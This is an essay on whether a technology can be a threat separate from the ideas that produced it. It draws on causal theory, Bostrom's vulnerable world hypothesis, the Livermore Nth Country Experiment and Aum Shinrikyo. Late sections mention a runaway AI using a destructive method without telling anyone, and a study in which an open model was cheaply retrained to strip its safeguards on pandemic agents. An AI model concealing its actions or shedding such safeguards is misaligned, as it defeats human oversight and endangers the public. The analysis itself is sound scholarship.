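# Whether a technology can be a separate threat from the ideas that produced it

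## The question, and four things "separate" can mean

Every technology starts as human ideas about how part of the world works, how a device could exploit it, and what the device would be for. If the device proves dangerous, the danger could come from the device itself or from the ideas that led to it. Whether a technology can be a threat separate from those ideas is a philosophical and legal question. It also matters in practice, because people who want to prevent a catastrophe have to know what to guard, ban, clear away or argue against.

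Artificial intelligence (AI) has sharpened the dispute. Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, told a London audience in October 2026 that AI is unlike the atom bomb because "AIs are agents, not tools" (The Nerve, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, 2026). By his definition, an agent makes decisions and a tool does not, however dangerous it may be (Jiménez Barca, *Yuval Noah Harari*, 2026). The scientist Michael Nielsen instead argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the danger of artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any mental task, is the power that deep knowledge of the world confers, whether people or runaway machines wield it.

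Harari's view implies that a list of the world's dangers needs an entry for the machine alongside the entries for bad ideas, while Nielsen's implies that the machine matters mostly as a very fast route to dangerous knowledge. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the vague words "idea" and "separate". It helps to define both more precisely before asking who has the better case.

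### Four kinds of idea, and the thing itself

An idea here is content that people can hold, write down and pass on. This covers at least four things, and all four are behind the atom bomb. Knowledge is an understanding of how some part of the world works, in this case nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms with a release of energy. A design is the specification or procedure for making a particular device, including the quantity of uranium and the means of driving the pieces together. A purpose is what a maker or user wants the device to do, such as destroy a city or frighten a rival. A doctrine is a shared belief about what should be done, such as deterrence, the belief that a state should keep bombs so that nobody dares attack it. The technology is the made thing in operation, rather than any of these ideas. In this case, it is several tons of metal and explosive in an aircraft.

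Technical knowledge and doctrine occur separately more often than one might expect. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari imagines the most brilliant physicist in the world, who cannot build a bomb on her own. She needs miners to dig the uranium, engineers for the reactor and the centrifuges, and farmers to feed everybody. Her knowledge is also not enough without an ideology, which someone has to supply to bind millions of people to the project.

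A design can also go unbuilt indefinitely. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that Taylor did not want to describe it. According to Nielsen, McPhee's book prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs for home-made bombs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. The leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, had an apocalyptic creed and fully intended to act on it. They bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium, but they never had a bomb.

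"The danger lies in the ideas" can mean at least four things. Someone who blames fission physics and someone who blames deterrence would both accept the sentence but agree on very little else. Abolishing deterrence, for example, would still leave the physics available in university libraries.

In this report, a threat is a possible source of serious harm, and a risk is a threat together with its probability and severity. Putting a good fence around a minefield makes the risk much smaller but leaves the threat the same. Most of what follows concerns threats, because the dispute is over which sources of harm belong on the list, but defining "separate" precisely also requires probabilities.

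AI systems fit this scheme with one complication, which comes from how people make them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers begin by gathering and filtering an immense number of examples, mostly text, from across the internet. They run these through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When the network makes mistakes, the training software adjusts the strengths, and over weeks or months the network comes to capture patterns that no engineer wrote in by hand. Developers call this stage pre-training. They then refine the model by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising ones that people dislike. For mathematics and computer code, they can also reward answers that are verified as correct. Some of the material in this later stage is now synthetic, meaning that other software, often another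 AI model, produced it. To turn the finished model into an AI agent, developers connect it to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. The goal usually comes from a user, in ordinary language.

Human ideas thus get into an AI model by two routes, the engineers' design and the human writing on which they train it, whereas they get into a bomb only through its design. How far an AI model is just human ideas rearranged needs a discussion of its own. Here, "the technology" has to mean the whole system as it runs, because the same model can behave differently in different systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that a language model often complies with harmful requests more readily as an agent than as a chatbot, even though its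 training data are the same.

### Four tests

Someone who calls a technology a separate threat could mean any of four things. Each meaning has a test, and each test has a difficult case.

The origin test is the bluntest of the four. A technology passes if it would have existed without the idea. Almost no made thing does, which is why people who locate the danger in ideas like to begin here. A lost recipe is an awkward case for them. Suppose a chemist works out a new nerve poison, fills forty steel drums with it, burns the notebook and dies without telling anyone. The poison fails the origin test because it could not have been made without the recipe. But the recipe is gone, while the drums are still in the shed and have begun to rust. If the danger "really" lies in the idea, then it strangely lies in something that no longer exists anywhere.

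The withdrawal test is about the present. A technology passes as a separate threat if it would stay dangerous were the idea behind it taken away now. Mines left in a valley after a peace treaty pass. Army engineers laid them to keep an enemy out, and although that purpose has lapsed and both governments intend to honor the treaty, a mine still explodes when a farmer steps on it. The case also shows that anyone using the test first has to decide which idea to withdraw. The mines would stay dangerous if armies also gave up the doctrine that it is acceptable to mine farmland. If the knowledge and the design were withdrawn as well, so that nobody remembered what a mine is, the valley would be more dangerous than before, because nobody could clear it or would think of putting up a fence.

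The surprise test is whether the harm comes from properties that no maker or user had in mind. Suppose a couple's son, at thirty, empties the pension fund he manages through a fraud too complex for either parent to follow. They never imagined this crime, but they did set out to raise someone who would think for himself, and every parent knows in a general way that such people sometimes do wrong. They had the possibility in mind but not the particular act, so the test gives no firm answer until someone decides how specifically to describe what he did. The result can also change over time. A second fraud, after his first conviction, would surprise nobody, though he would be just as separate from his parents as before. This suggests that the test measures what people can foresee at least as much as it measures the thing they made.

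A technology passes the remaining test, the decision test, if it selects the harmful act itself and no person has selected it. Nielsen mentions the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, which was meant to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed the Soviet leadership. Suppose a similar system is still running after the last of its builders has died, and it launches its missiles when its sensors detect a flash and the conditions for launch are met. No living person chose the moment of launch, but the builders chose the targets and wrote the rule decades earlier. On that reading, people did select the act, in advance and conditionally, so the system fails the decision test. It still passes the withdrawal test, because its builders' minds were out of reach while the missiles were still in their silos. Much of the argument over AI depends on where carrying out a stored decision ends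 and making a new one begins, which this example does not settle.

The cases give different results on the remaining tests. The poison and the mines hurt people in the way their makers intended, so neither passes the surprise test, and neither selects anything. The retaliation system also fails the surprise test, unless the flash that triggered it came from a meteor rather than an attack. The son passes the withdrawal test, because his parents can't stop him by changing their minds, and he passes the decision test if anyone does. He might also pass the origin test, since many children are conceived without anyone planning it.

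So a person who calls AI a separate threat and a person who denies it can both be right if they are applying different tests. Harari's claim is about the decision test. Nielsen can accept it fully and still maintain that the danger comes from the power, whether or not a machine makes the decisions. Nielsen says explicitly that the argument does not depend on rogue machines being impossible.

### The withdrawal test in symbols

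The withdrawal test is the one that best repays a formal statement. Let D stand for "the device exists", I for "people still act on the idea" and H for the harm. Each takes the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. On this test the device is a separate threat if

P(H | do(D=1, I=0)) > P(H | do(D=0, I=0)).

In words: with the idea out of action, the harm is more probable with the device than without it.

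The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and distinguishes intervening from observing. An ordinary conditional probability, P(H | D=1), is the chance of harm given that one has observed the device to exist. With do(D=1), somebody sets D to 1, regardless of what would normally have determined it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that leads her to eat bananas and also gives her migraines. The bananas don't cause the migraines, but an onlooker might well think they do, because the chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on days when she doesn't. If someone gives her a banana, or keeps bananas from her, without regard to her potassium, the chance is 0.26 either way. The intervention breaks the link between the deficiency and eating bananas,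 so only the effect of the bananas themselves could make the two chances differ.

The same problem arises with minefields. Armies lay mines where they fight hardest, and those places also tend to have live shells in the ditches, rifles in the barns and no working hospital. A surveyor who compared mined valleys with unmined ones after a war would blame the mines for harm that came from all of these. Setting D by intervention means imagining the same valley with and without the mines, changing nothing else about it.

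The following example uses invented numbers to show how the test works. Let H be the event that an explosion kills or maims at least one villager within a year. Let I = 1 if the armies still aim to deny the valley to the enemy, and I = 0 if they have given up that aim.

| Probability of H in a year | Mines in the ground (D=1) | No mines (D=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Armies still fighting for the valley (I=1) | 0.60 | 0.25 |
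| Peace treaty in force (I=0) | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The test uses only the bottom row, where the risk is 0.20 with the mines and 0.01 without them, so the mines are a separate threat. In a hundred such valleys at peace, we would expect an explosion to hurt somebody in twenty if the mines stay and in one if they are removed. The table also shows how much the idea contributed to the danger. In the mined valley, the treaty alone lowers the risk from 0.60 to 0.20, a reduction of two thirds. Further peacemaking will not remove the rest, because that requires clearing the mines.

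The standard name for the quantity in that bottom row, 0.20 minus 0.01, is a controlled direct effect (Pearl, 2013, *Direct and Indirect Effects*). It is the change in an outcome when one varies a cause while holding whatever lies between the two at a chosen value. Most devices do harm through people, who pick the device up and act on an idea about what to do with it, and the withdrawal test holds their behavior fixed.

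Whether a cause has a direct effect can depend on the values at which the other variables are held. Pearl describes a patient for whom a drug works only in the presence of aspirin, so the drug has no effect when aspirin is held at zero but has one at some positive dose. An atom bomb in a guarded vault resembles that drug. It adds enormously to the danger when combined with people who mean to use it (I=1) and almost nothing without them (I=0). Under Pearl's broadest definition, a cause has a controlled direct effect if it makes a difference at at least one setting of the other variables, so the bomb would qualify. The withdrawal test is stricter because it requires a difference at I=0.

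In another respect, the test is too easy to pass. Warheads corrode and guards have accidents, so even if nobody wanted to use it, a bomb in a vault might add a one-in-a-million chance per year of contaminated groundwater. Because that is more than zero, the bomb counts as a separate threat under the inequality, as does nearly every toxic, heavy or sharp object. It makes more sense to consider the size of the difference as well as its sign, and to treat separateness as a matter of degree. The difference is 0.19 for the mines and almost zero for the bomb in the vault.

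Two further limits matter more for weapons like the bomb than for mines. One is practical. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) introduces the controlled direct effect by treating both factors as things one can manipulate. A peace treaty comes fairly close to manipulating I, but nobody can switch off nuclear deterrence for a year to see what the warheads do by themselves. In such cases the probabilities have to come from argument and analogy, and people will disagree about them.

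The other limit is that a device can sustain an idea. A state that owns bombs acquires budgets, officers and strategists whose job is to think about using them, and a doctrine that might have faded persists. Setting I to 0 ignores this link, so the calculation leaves out any danger the device creates by keeping people committed to the idea. The withdrawal test may therefore understate what a technology contributes, though it will not often overstate it.

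### Why a cause in the middle is still a cause

Nearly every technology fails the origin test, because it would not exist without the ideas that produced it, but this does not rule it out as a separate threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the philosopher David Lewis's theory, in which one event depends causally on an earlier one if it would not have occurred without it. An event is a cause of an outcome if a chain of such dependences leads from the event to the outcome. Every link in the chain is therefore a cause, since the rest of the chain leads from it to the outcome.

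In the entry's example, an assassin aims at a dictator and fires. Halfway through its flight, the bullet is where it is only because the assassin took aim, and the dictator dies only because the bullet is there. The bullet fails the origin test as clearly as the drums of poison do, but it is still a cause of the death. A steel plate in front of the dictator would prevent the death without changing the assassin's intentions.

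Lewis also had a rule that the past should be held fixed when imagining that a link in a causal chain is missing. If the bullet had not been in the air, the assassin would still have aimed. Similarly, if there had been no bomb over Hiroshima on the morning of 6 August 1945, physicists would have known just as much about fission and the war would have had the same aims, but the city would have been standing at noon. The imagined morning has the same ideas as the real one but lacks the device.

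A cause also doesn't have to guarantee its effect. Lewis imagined a bomb wired to a Geiger counter and set to explode if the counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes. A dial makes the explosion more or less likely. Someone turns the dial up and the bomb goes off. It might have gone off anyway, but turning the dial was a cause, because without it the chance would have been much lower. The withdrawal test compares probabilities for the same reason, so a mine still counts as a threat in a year when nobody steps on it.

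A defender of the ideas view could still deny that the device and the idea are two things. Lewis required a cause to be distinct from its effect. Nobody can write "Larry" without writing "rr", but writing "rr" doesn't cause the writing of "Larry", because it is part of it. Perhaps a technology is an idea in physical form, and the two are related in the same way. The earlier cases are evidence against this. As far as anyone knows, Taylor's simple bomb is a design that has never been built, while the forty drums are a product for which there is no recipe. A technology and the idea for it can therefore each exist without the other, so neither is part of the other.

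Lawyers use the term "proximate cause" to talk about links in the middle of a causal chain. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, defines it as a relation among three things. The bomb is a proximate cause of the ruined city relative to fission physics, because any influence the physics had on the city ran through the bomb. This nearness is objective but comparative, just as New York is closer to Boston than Philadelphia is, and the comparison is always with another cause on the same path. The physics is in turn nearer to the ruin than whatever led to the physics, and nothing in the definition makes the more distant cause the real one.

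### The root-cause objection

One can accept all of this and still feel that the focus is in the wrong place. A country that clears one valley of mines while its factories make more has hardly dealt with the problem. On this view, a harm should count against its first source, and everything after that source only transmits it. The bomb, for example, transmits what the physicists and the generals put into the world. Historians explaining a great event often trace its causes back and hold the earliest one responsible. Lewis's theory supports them to the extent that it makes causation transitive, meaning that if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third.

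The chain goes back further than the idea. The chemists who split uranium in 1938 relied on technologies such as neutron sources and electrical counters. They also had teachers and salaries, and uranium was in the ground long before anybody had a theory of it. Every chain that leads back to an idea can be followed further, through other ideas and instruments, and eventually to facts about the planet that nobody thought up. If only the first source is a threat, then fission physics is a middle link like the bomb, and the objector's argument implies that neither is a threat. Francis Bacon, a lawyer as well as a philosopher, made the practical point four centuries ago that it would be an infinite task for the law to judge the causes of causes. Philosophers also dispute transitivity, and those who reject it would not let the objector assume that responsibility carries all the way down a long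 chain.

A more careful objector stops tracing causes at the last point where a person could have chosen otherwise, and argues that this person was acting on an idea. This is a sensible stopping rule, and courts use similar rules. In *Atlantic Coast Line Railroad v. Daniels*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Liability)*, the court observed that every effect results from a combination of causes in the broad sense of the word. It said that "cause" has a different meaning in law, tied to whether someone's wrongful or negligent act disturbed the normal course of things.

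But the rule of stopping at the last human choice is for finding the condition for which an agent should bear responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on causation in the law, distinguishes this from finding the condition that best explains an outcome. The rule may identify the general who should answer for a minefield, but knowing who is responsible doesn't protect a farmer from the mines. The rule also assumes that a person chose every harmful act, which Harari denies in the case of AI.

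## The argument that dangerous knowledge is the real threat

The root-cause objection is most persuasive when the idea it blames is scientific knowledge. Governments can drop a doctrine and generals retire, but nobody can repeal nuclear fission. On this view, a bomb or an engineered virus is just one of the forms that a dangerous understanding of nature can take, and people who guard against such things one at a time are looking in the wrong place. The argument has four steps:

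1. Deep understanding of the world serves harmful ends as well as good ones.
2. Some of it would make mass destruction easy.
3. People who have found such knowledge cannot unlearn it.
4. The knowledge is therefore the real threat, and particular technologies are only outlets for it.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if knowledge is enough, or nearly enough, to cause the harm. People who make the argument often leave this assumption unstated, although it is the easiest part to test.

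### The case for the premises

Quantum mechanics is the usual example of knowledge that has both good and harmful uses. It led to semiconductors, to much of modern materials science and molecular biology, and to nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes at length, the mathematician John von Neumann argued more generally that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them.

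In more recent cases from biology, doctors use altered viruses to treat spinal muscular atrophy and melanoma. Improving these treatments means learning to control how a virus behaves in the body, and someone who can weaken one of its properties can often strengthen it too. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) admits that this is only a rule of thumb and that it doesn't fit the nuclear bomb, which depends on crossing the threshold for a chain reaction, not on adjusting a property by degrees. Nielsen treats the overall balance of good and harm from deeper understanding as an empirical question about the universe we happen to live in.

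The second premise is harder to support, because the best evidence for it would be a catastrophe. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom approaches it through a thought experiment. When the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he had no way of knowing how hard a bomb would be to make. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. He thinks that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities, and that civilization might not have survived.

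The cost of energy does not rule out such a world. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that buying the energy of a one-kiloton explosion as electricity, at five cents a kilowatt-hour, would cost around $50,000. The B83, an American hydrogen bomb, delivers the same energy for about $8,000. Fire is a familiar example of a tiny input causing great damage. Anyone can start one for nothing, and in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire.

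The argument assumes that there is a "recipe for ruin", Nielsen's name for a cheap and simple procedure that would end humanity or come close to it. Nobody knows of one, so the premise is a conjecture, though a respectable one. Expert opinion is a poor guide to whether one exists. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the American naval academy, told President Truman that the atom bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks that people will probably find a recipe for ruin eventually, while Bostrom treats the matter as open and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that no such thing exists.

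In Nielsen's account, the danger also depends on more than knowledge, because whether a recipe is ruinous depends on accidental facts about the place where somebody tries it. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium can take the oxygen it needs from carbon dioxide, and once a chemist there understands this, a single spark could set the deserts alight. The same chemistry is in textbooks on Earth, where it poses no such danger because the sand is mostly silica.

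For the third premise, Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn of possible inventions. Most of the balls so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. We are good at inventing things but have no way to un-invent them.

In the thought experiment, Szilard tries to keep his discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, many physicists will lose their jobs and have time to wonder about the reason for the ban. Some will work it out, and some of those will want to impress their friends by telling them. Scientists abroad will make the same discovery independently in any case.

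This shows that knowledge is hard to suppress when many people are close to finding it, but not that every discovery is bound to happen. Nielsen points out that the number of possible technologies grows exponentially with their complexity, so people will invent almost none of them. Some black balls may stay in the urn for good, and which ones do depends partly on what scientists choose to look for.

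Some people think making lists of dangerous technologies is a mistake. They argue that knowledge helps produce more knowledge, so new dangers will arrive ever faster, and sooner or later we will fail to stop one. A civilization with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each new danger has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred of them (0.99^100) and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five hundred.

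But this calculation treats the dangers as independent, as if nothing people learned from dealing with one could help with the next. The same growth of knowledge also produces vaccines, detectors and better locks. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close, for example when somebody invents an affordable protection. He doesn't assume that protection will always come in time, and for nuclear explosions it may never come. The pace of invention is therefore a good reason to worry about the order in which inventions arrive, but it doesn't settle whether the inventions or the knowledge behind them should count as the threat.

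### What counts as knowledge

The best-known slogan for the argument comes from Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century as requiring rare materials, closely guarded information or large industrial programs. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require none of these. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. Uranium must be mined and refined, whereas anyone can copy an idea for free. Joy's remedy was to give up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

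Joy was also alarmed that the new technologies could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one self-copying robot or organism can become many. This ability belongs to the technology itself. An engineered microbe spreading through a forest would keep spreading even if everyone who understood it lost their memory overnight, so it would pass the withdrawal test more clearly than a minefield, which stays where it is. The most frightening part of Joy's article therefore supports the view that a technology can be a separate threat.

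Bostrom's urn isn't evidence that ideas rather than machines are the threat either, because he uses "technology" in an extremely broad sense. Along with machines, it covers scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques, ideologies and memes, so a black ball could be a device or an ideology. This broad definition suits his question of whether civilization could survive its own inventiveness.

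He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The danger thus comes from a combination of invention, institutions and motives.

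Bostrom describes several ways this could happen, and knowledge plays a different part in each. With "easy nukes", civilization survives only because people don't know how to make the weapon, which is what the four-step argument needs. In his "safe first strike" case, rival powers have had the weapons for years, and the danger is that whoever shoots first comes out nearly unharmed. In a worse version of global warming, millions of people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as saving money, and forgetting how an engine works wouldn't help if the engines kept running. More knowledge would make the world safer in another of his cases, where an experiment destroys the world because the scientists misjudged it, much as American physicists misjudged the yield of a hydrogen bomb in 1954.

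The narrower concept of an information hazard fits the argument better. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The paper's typology includes data hazards, such as the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb, and idea hazards, in which a general idea is dangerous even without the details. These correspond fairly well to a design and to knowledge, respectively. The typology also includes attention hazards, in which someone makes matters worse by pointing to facts that are already public. Ted Taylor created one with his remark about a simple bomb. He gave no instructions, but he let readers know that the problem was worth working on.

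Bostrom's typology includes an "artificial intelligence hazard", which fits poorly with the other entries. The threat comes mainly from the cognitive sophistication of a computer program. A program is information in the sense that someone can copy it onto a disk. But this hazard comes from the program when it runs, whereas a blueprint is harmless until a person reads it and acts. If running programs count as information, then the claim that the danger lies in information is no longer a claim about human ideas.

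### Loss of control as a special case

The same difficulty affects Nielsen's argument, which goes furthest in treating AI as an outlet for knowledge. Nielsen imagines a sceptic telling him that his real worry is scientific ingenuity in the service of destruction, not superintelligence, and he agrees. Superintelligent systems matter to him mainly because they could quickly uncover dangers that people would otherwise take centuries to find, or never find. In *Which Future?*, he calls loss of control to such a system "a special case of the broader argument", which concerns destructive power that is hard to defend against. He writes that the problem lies in any deep understanding of how the world is structured, not in the systems. He compares training an AI system to behave well with making matches safe. Societies mostly control fire by changing the match's surroundings, through measures such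 as building materials, alarms and the fire code.

Nielsen added a postscript to his 2025 essay that June, after a friend asked for the best criticisms of it. One came from Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague, who argued that if one superintelligent system ends up dominating the world, alignment (getting the system to want what its makers intend) is the goal after all. Nielsen replied that alignment is a subsidiary goal, and that companies will always supply plenty of it because customers want obedient products.

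This reply is about what a conscientious researcher should work on over the next year. It doesn't show that the system's own aims are irrelevant to the danger, which in Byrnes's scenario depends almost entirely on them.

A runaway system might also work out a means of destruction that no human had ever understood, and use it without telling anyone. This could fairly be called dangerous knowledge, but it would exist only in the running machine, so making people forget things would not help. Nielsen's argument can accommodate this case because his concern is the power itself, but for the same reason it can't be used to show that the threat lies in human ideas.

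Nielsen also treats the machine as more than an outlet at times. In the 2025 essay, he says that the existence of superintelligence is itself the problem, because it would greatly reduce the expertise and resources that a destructive project needs. A technology that makes other dangers arrive sooner and with fewer resources is a cause of them, just as the dial on Lewis's bomb is.

### Whether knowledge is enough

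In the spring of 1964, the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore began a secret project to find out how much of the information needed to make a nuclear bomb was in published sources. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the strategists' term for the unknown next country to get nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, has collected the surviving reports, but officials have removed most of the physics from them.

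The laboratory picked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a weapon that would have a real effect on a small nation's foreign relations. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for another job at the laboratory in 1966. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but nothing secret. They had to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer might give away an answer by raising an eyebrow.

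The project was meant to last a year and took three. The participants thought they could have finished much sooner with a uranium bomb of the type that destroyed Hiroshima. They chose a plutonium design partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that the government of a real Nth country might care more about quick results. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, the participants had a final draft detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. The weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for a truck. According to Dobson, the veteran weapons designer James Frank told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

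This is strong evidence that secrecy was not protecting the design. But it is limited, because nobody built the device and the favorable verdict came from the laboratory's own experts. The participants were also unusually able. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, so library research alone could not get them that far.

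The designers had one great advantage over the physicists at Los Alamos during the war, as they acknowledged: they knew that a bomb could be built. That knowledge is an example of Bostrom's idea hazard, because it had no technical content but still spared them the doubt their predecessors had worked under. The laboratory later left just two facts about the experiment unclassified, that the designers had used only open sources and that they had succeeded. Those facts would have encouraged a government wondering whether to try building a bomb.

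The three physicists had a design but still lacked plutonium and the means to produce it. An appendix to their report identifies plutonium production as the weapon's major expense. It estimates that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million in the money of the time, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Nearly sixty years later, the National Security Archive still describes access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

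The small number of nuclear powers also suggests that, for the atom bomb at least, knowledge is far from enough. The basic physics has been public since 1945, yet when Bostrom was writing, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no non-state group was thought ever to have had one. Treaties and diplomacy explain part of this, because some governments that could have built bombs agreed not to. But they don't explain why Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, which both tried to get nuclear weapons, failed.

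### Skill that nobody wrote down

A blueprint provides no materials, and it may not convey enough understanding to build a bomb either. At the briefings on the experiment, Frank recalled a common postwar belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper that a spy could carry to another country. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

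The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the fullest case for this in a 1995 article on tacit knowledge and the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and by working alongside others, and that they could not fully write down. According to the National Security Archive's summary, weapons work depends on hard-won practical skill with explosives and electronics, and on the shared judgment of senior colleagues, who review each new proposal and have a feel for what will fail.

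If that is right, people can lose part of what it takes to make a bomb even if the textbooks survive. Suppose every state stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors. Nuclear weapons would then be partly uninvented, and a government that wanted them back would have to reinvent them instead of copying them. This contradicts Bostrom's remark that we can invent but cannot un-invent, and the third premise of the argument.

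The Livermore experiment counts partly against MacKenzie and Spinardi. Three newcomers, cut off from the advice of experienced colleagues, still produced a design that impressed an expert. But the design was only on paper, and much of the tacit skill in question lies in making parts that work as designed. Any future reinventors would also know, as the three did, that success was possible. Uninvention therefore seems more likely to delay the threat for a long time than to end it. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because the experiment timed the design work and didn't include making the parts.

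Tacit skill also fits badly into a choice between ideas and technologies, and the four-step argument does not account for it. It exists in trained people and the habits of their workplaces. It is not an idea in the relevant sense, because nobody can pass it on in writing, and it is not a made thing either.

Aum Shinrikyo was a cult with both dangerous knowledge and the intent to cause mass death. It began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Many were well educated, and some had considerable scientific expertise. After failing to win political power in 1990, the leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it, though most members knew nothing of this. The leaders set up chemical weapon, biological weapon and missile programs. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who writes that police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill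 over four million people.

The cult attacked several times with sarin and other agents. By Nielsen's account, it killed dozens of people and affected thousands. Townshend's figure is tens of thousands of times higher than the number of deaths. That figure is somewhat artificial, since it seems to assume that every dose reaches one person. But making a poison into a weapon includes finding a way to get it to people, and the cult largely failed to do that despite its money, scientists and determination.

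Aum is only one group, so it is weak evidence, and a luckier or more careful group might have done far more harm. Nielsen argues that people remember Aum because it was more competent than most groups with apocalyptic aims, and he fears that advanced AI could make such competence much more common.

### Whether AI closes the gap

If people with dangerous knowledge lack only the skill to use it, a machine that supplies the skill could remove that obstacle. Nielsen makes this argument in reply to people who say that an AI system tells a would-be attacker nothing that a search engine would not. Much of an outstanding scientist's work is combining scattered findings into something a person can act on, and AI systems keep getting better at this. If they become like a team of brilliant advisers, he argues, safety will depend on the restrictions developers build into them and no longer on the limits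 of their ability.

There is some evidence that such restrictions are weak. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt reported in 2023 that it had spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to give far more help with obtaining pandemic agents. The group concluded that releasing more capable models in the future would spread the ability to obtain such agents, however well developers had safeguarded the models. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on roughly 128,000 genomes, excluded from its training data viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The model performs very badly when asked for a virus that infects humans, but its makers warned that further training might undo the precaution.

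These results bear on the third premise. They suggest that keeping dangerous knowledge out of widely available models will be about as hard for developers as keeping his secret would have been for Szilard. They are weaker evidence on whether knowledge is enough, because they concern what a model can tell someone, not how much of that advice a beginner could use successfully in a laboratory. The experience of Aum's scientists is a reason not to assume that a beginner could use most of it.

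Nielsen concedes part of this in the 2024 essay, where he accepts that lack of intelligence is not the only thing that slows science down. Much scientific work depends on observations, some of which take a long time. He expects superintelligent systems to remove many of today's bottlenecks and run into new ones. Robots could gather data faster and on a larger scale than people, but no system could eliminate every delay.

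New knowledge can also lower a material barrier. Bostrom would discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium because a method that used less energy or fitted into a smaller building would make fissile material easier to get and harder to monitor. This is probably the best point in favor of the knowledge view, since the difficulty of getting materials is partly a result of what people don't yet know how to do.

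Using AI to rescue the argument, however, raises a problem. If an AI system only gives advice, a person still has to carry it out, and the old problems of skill and materials remain, though perhaps in a milder form. If the system runs the laboratory itself, ordering supplies, directing robots and correcting its own mistakes, those problems may well disappear. Destruction would then be easier, as Joy and Nielsen predict, but the technology would be more than an outlet for dangerous knowledge, because it would have supplied what that knowledge could not.

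A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much of the argument still holds. Suppose a thousand groups want to destroy a city. Some fraction of them know how, some fraction of those can get the materials, and some fraction of those have the skill to carry out the plan. Multiplying a thousand by these three fractions gives the expected number of attacks.

| Case | Know how | Can get materials | Can carry it out | Expected attacks |
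|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real atom bomb | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| The same, with the design on every phone | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The same, with materials easy to get | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Easy nukes, still a near-secret | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy nukes, after publication | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

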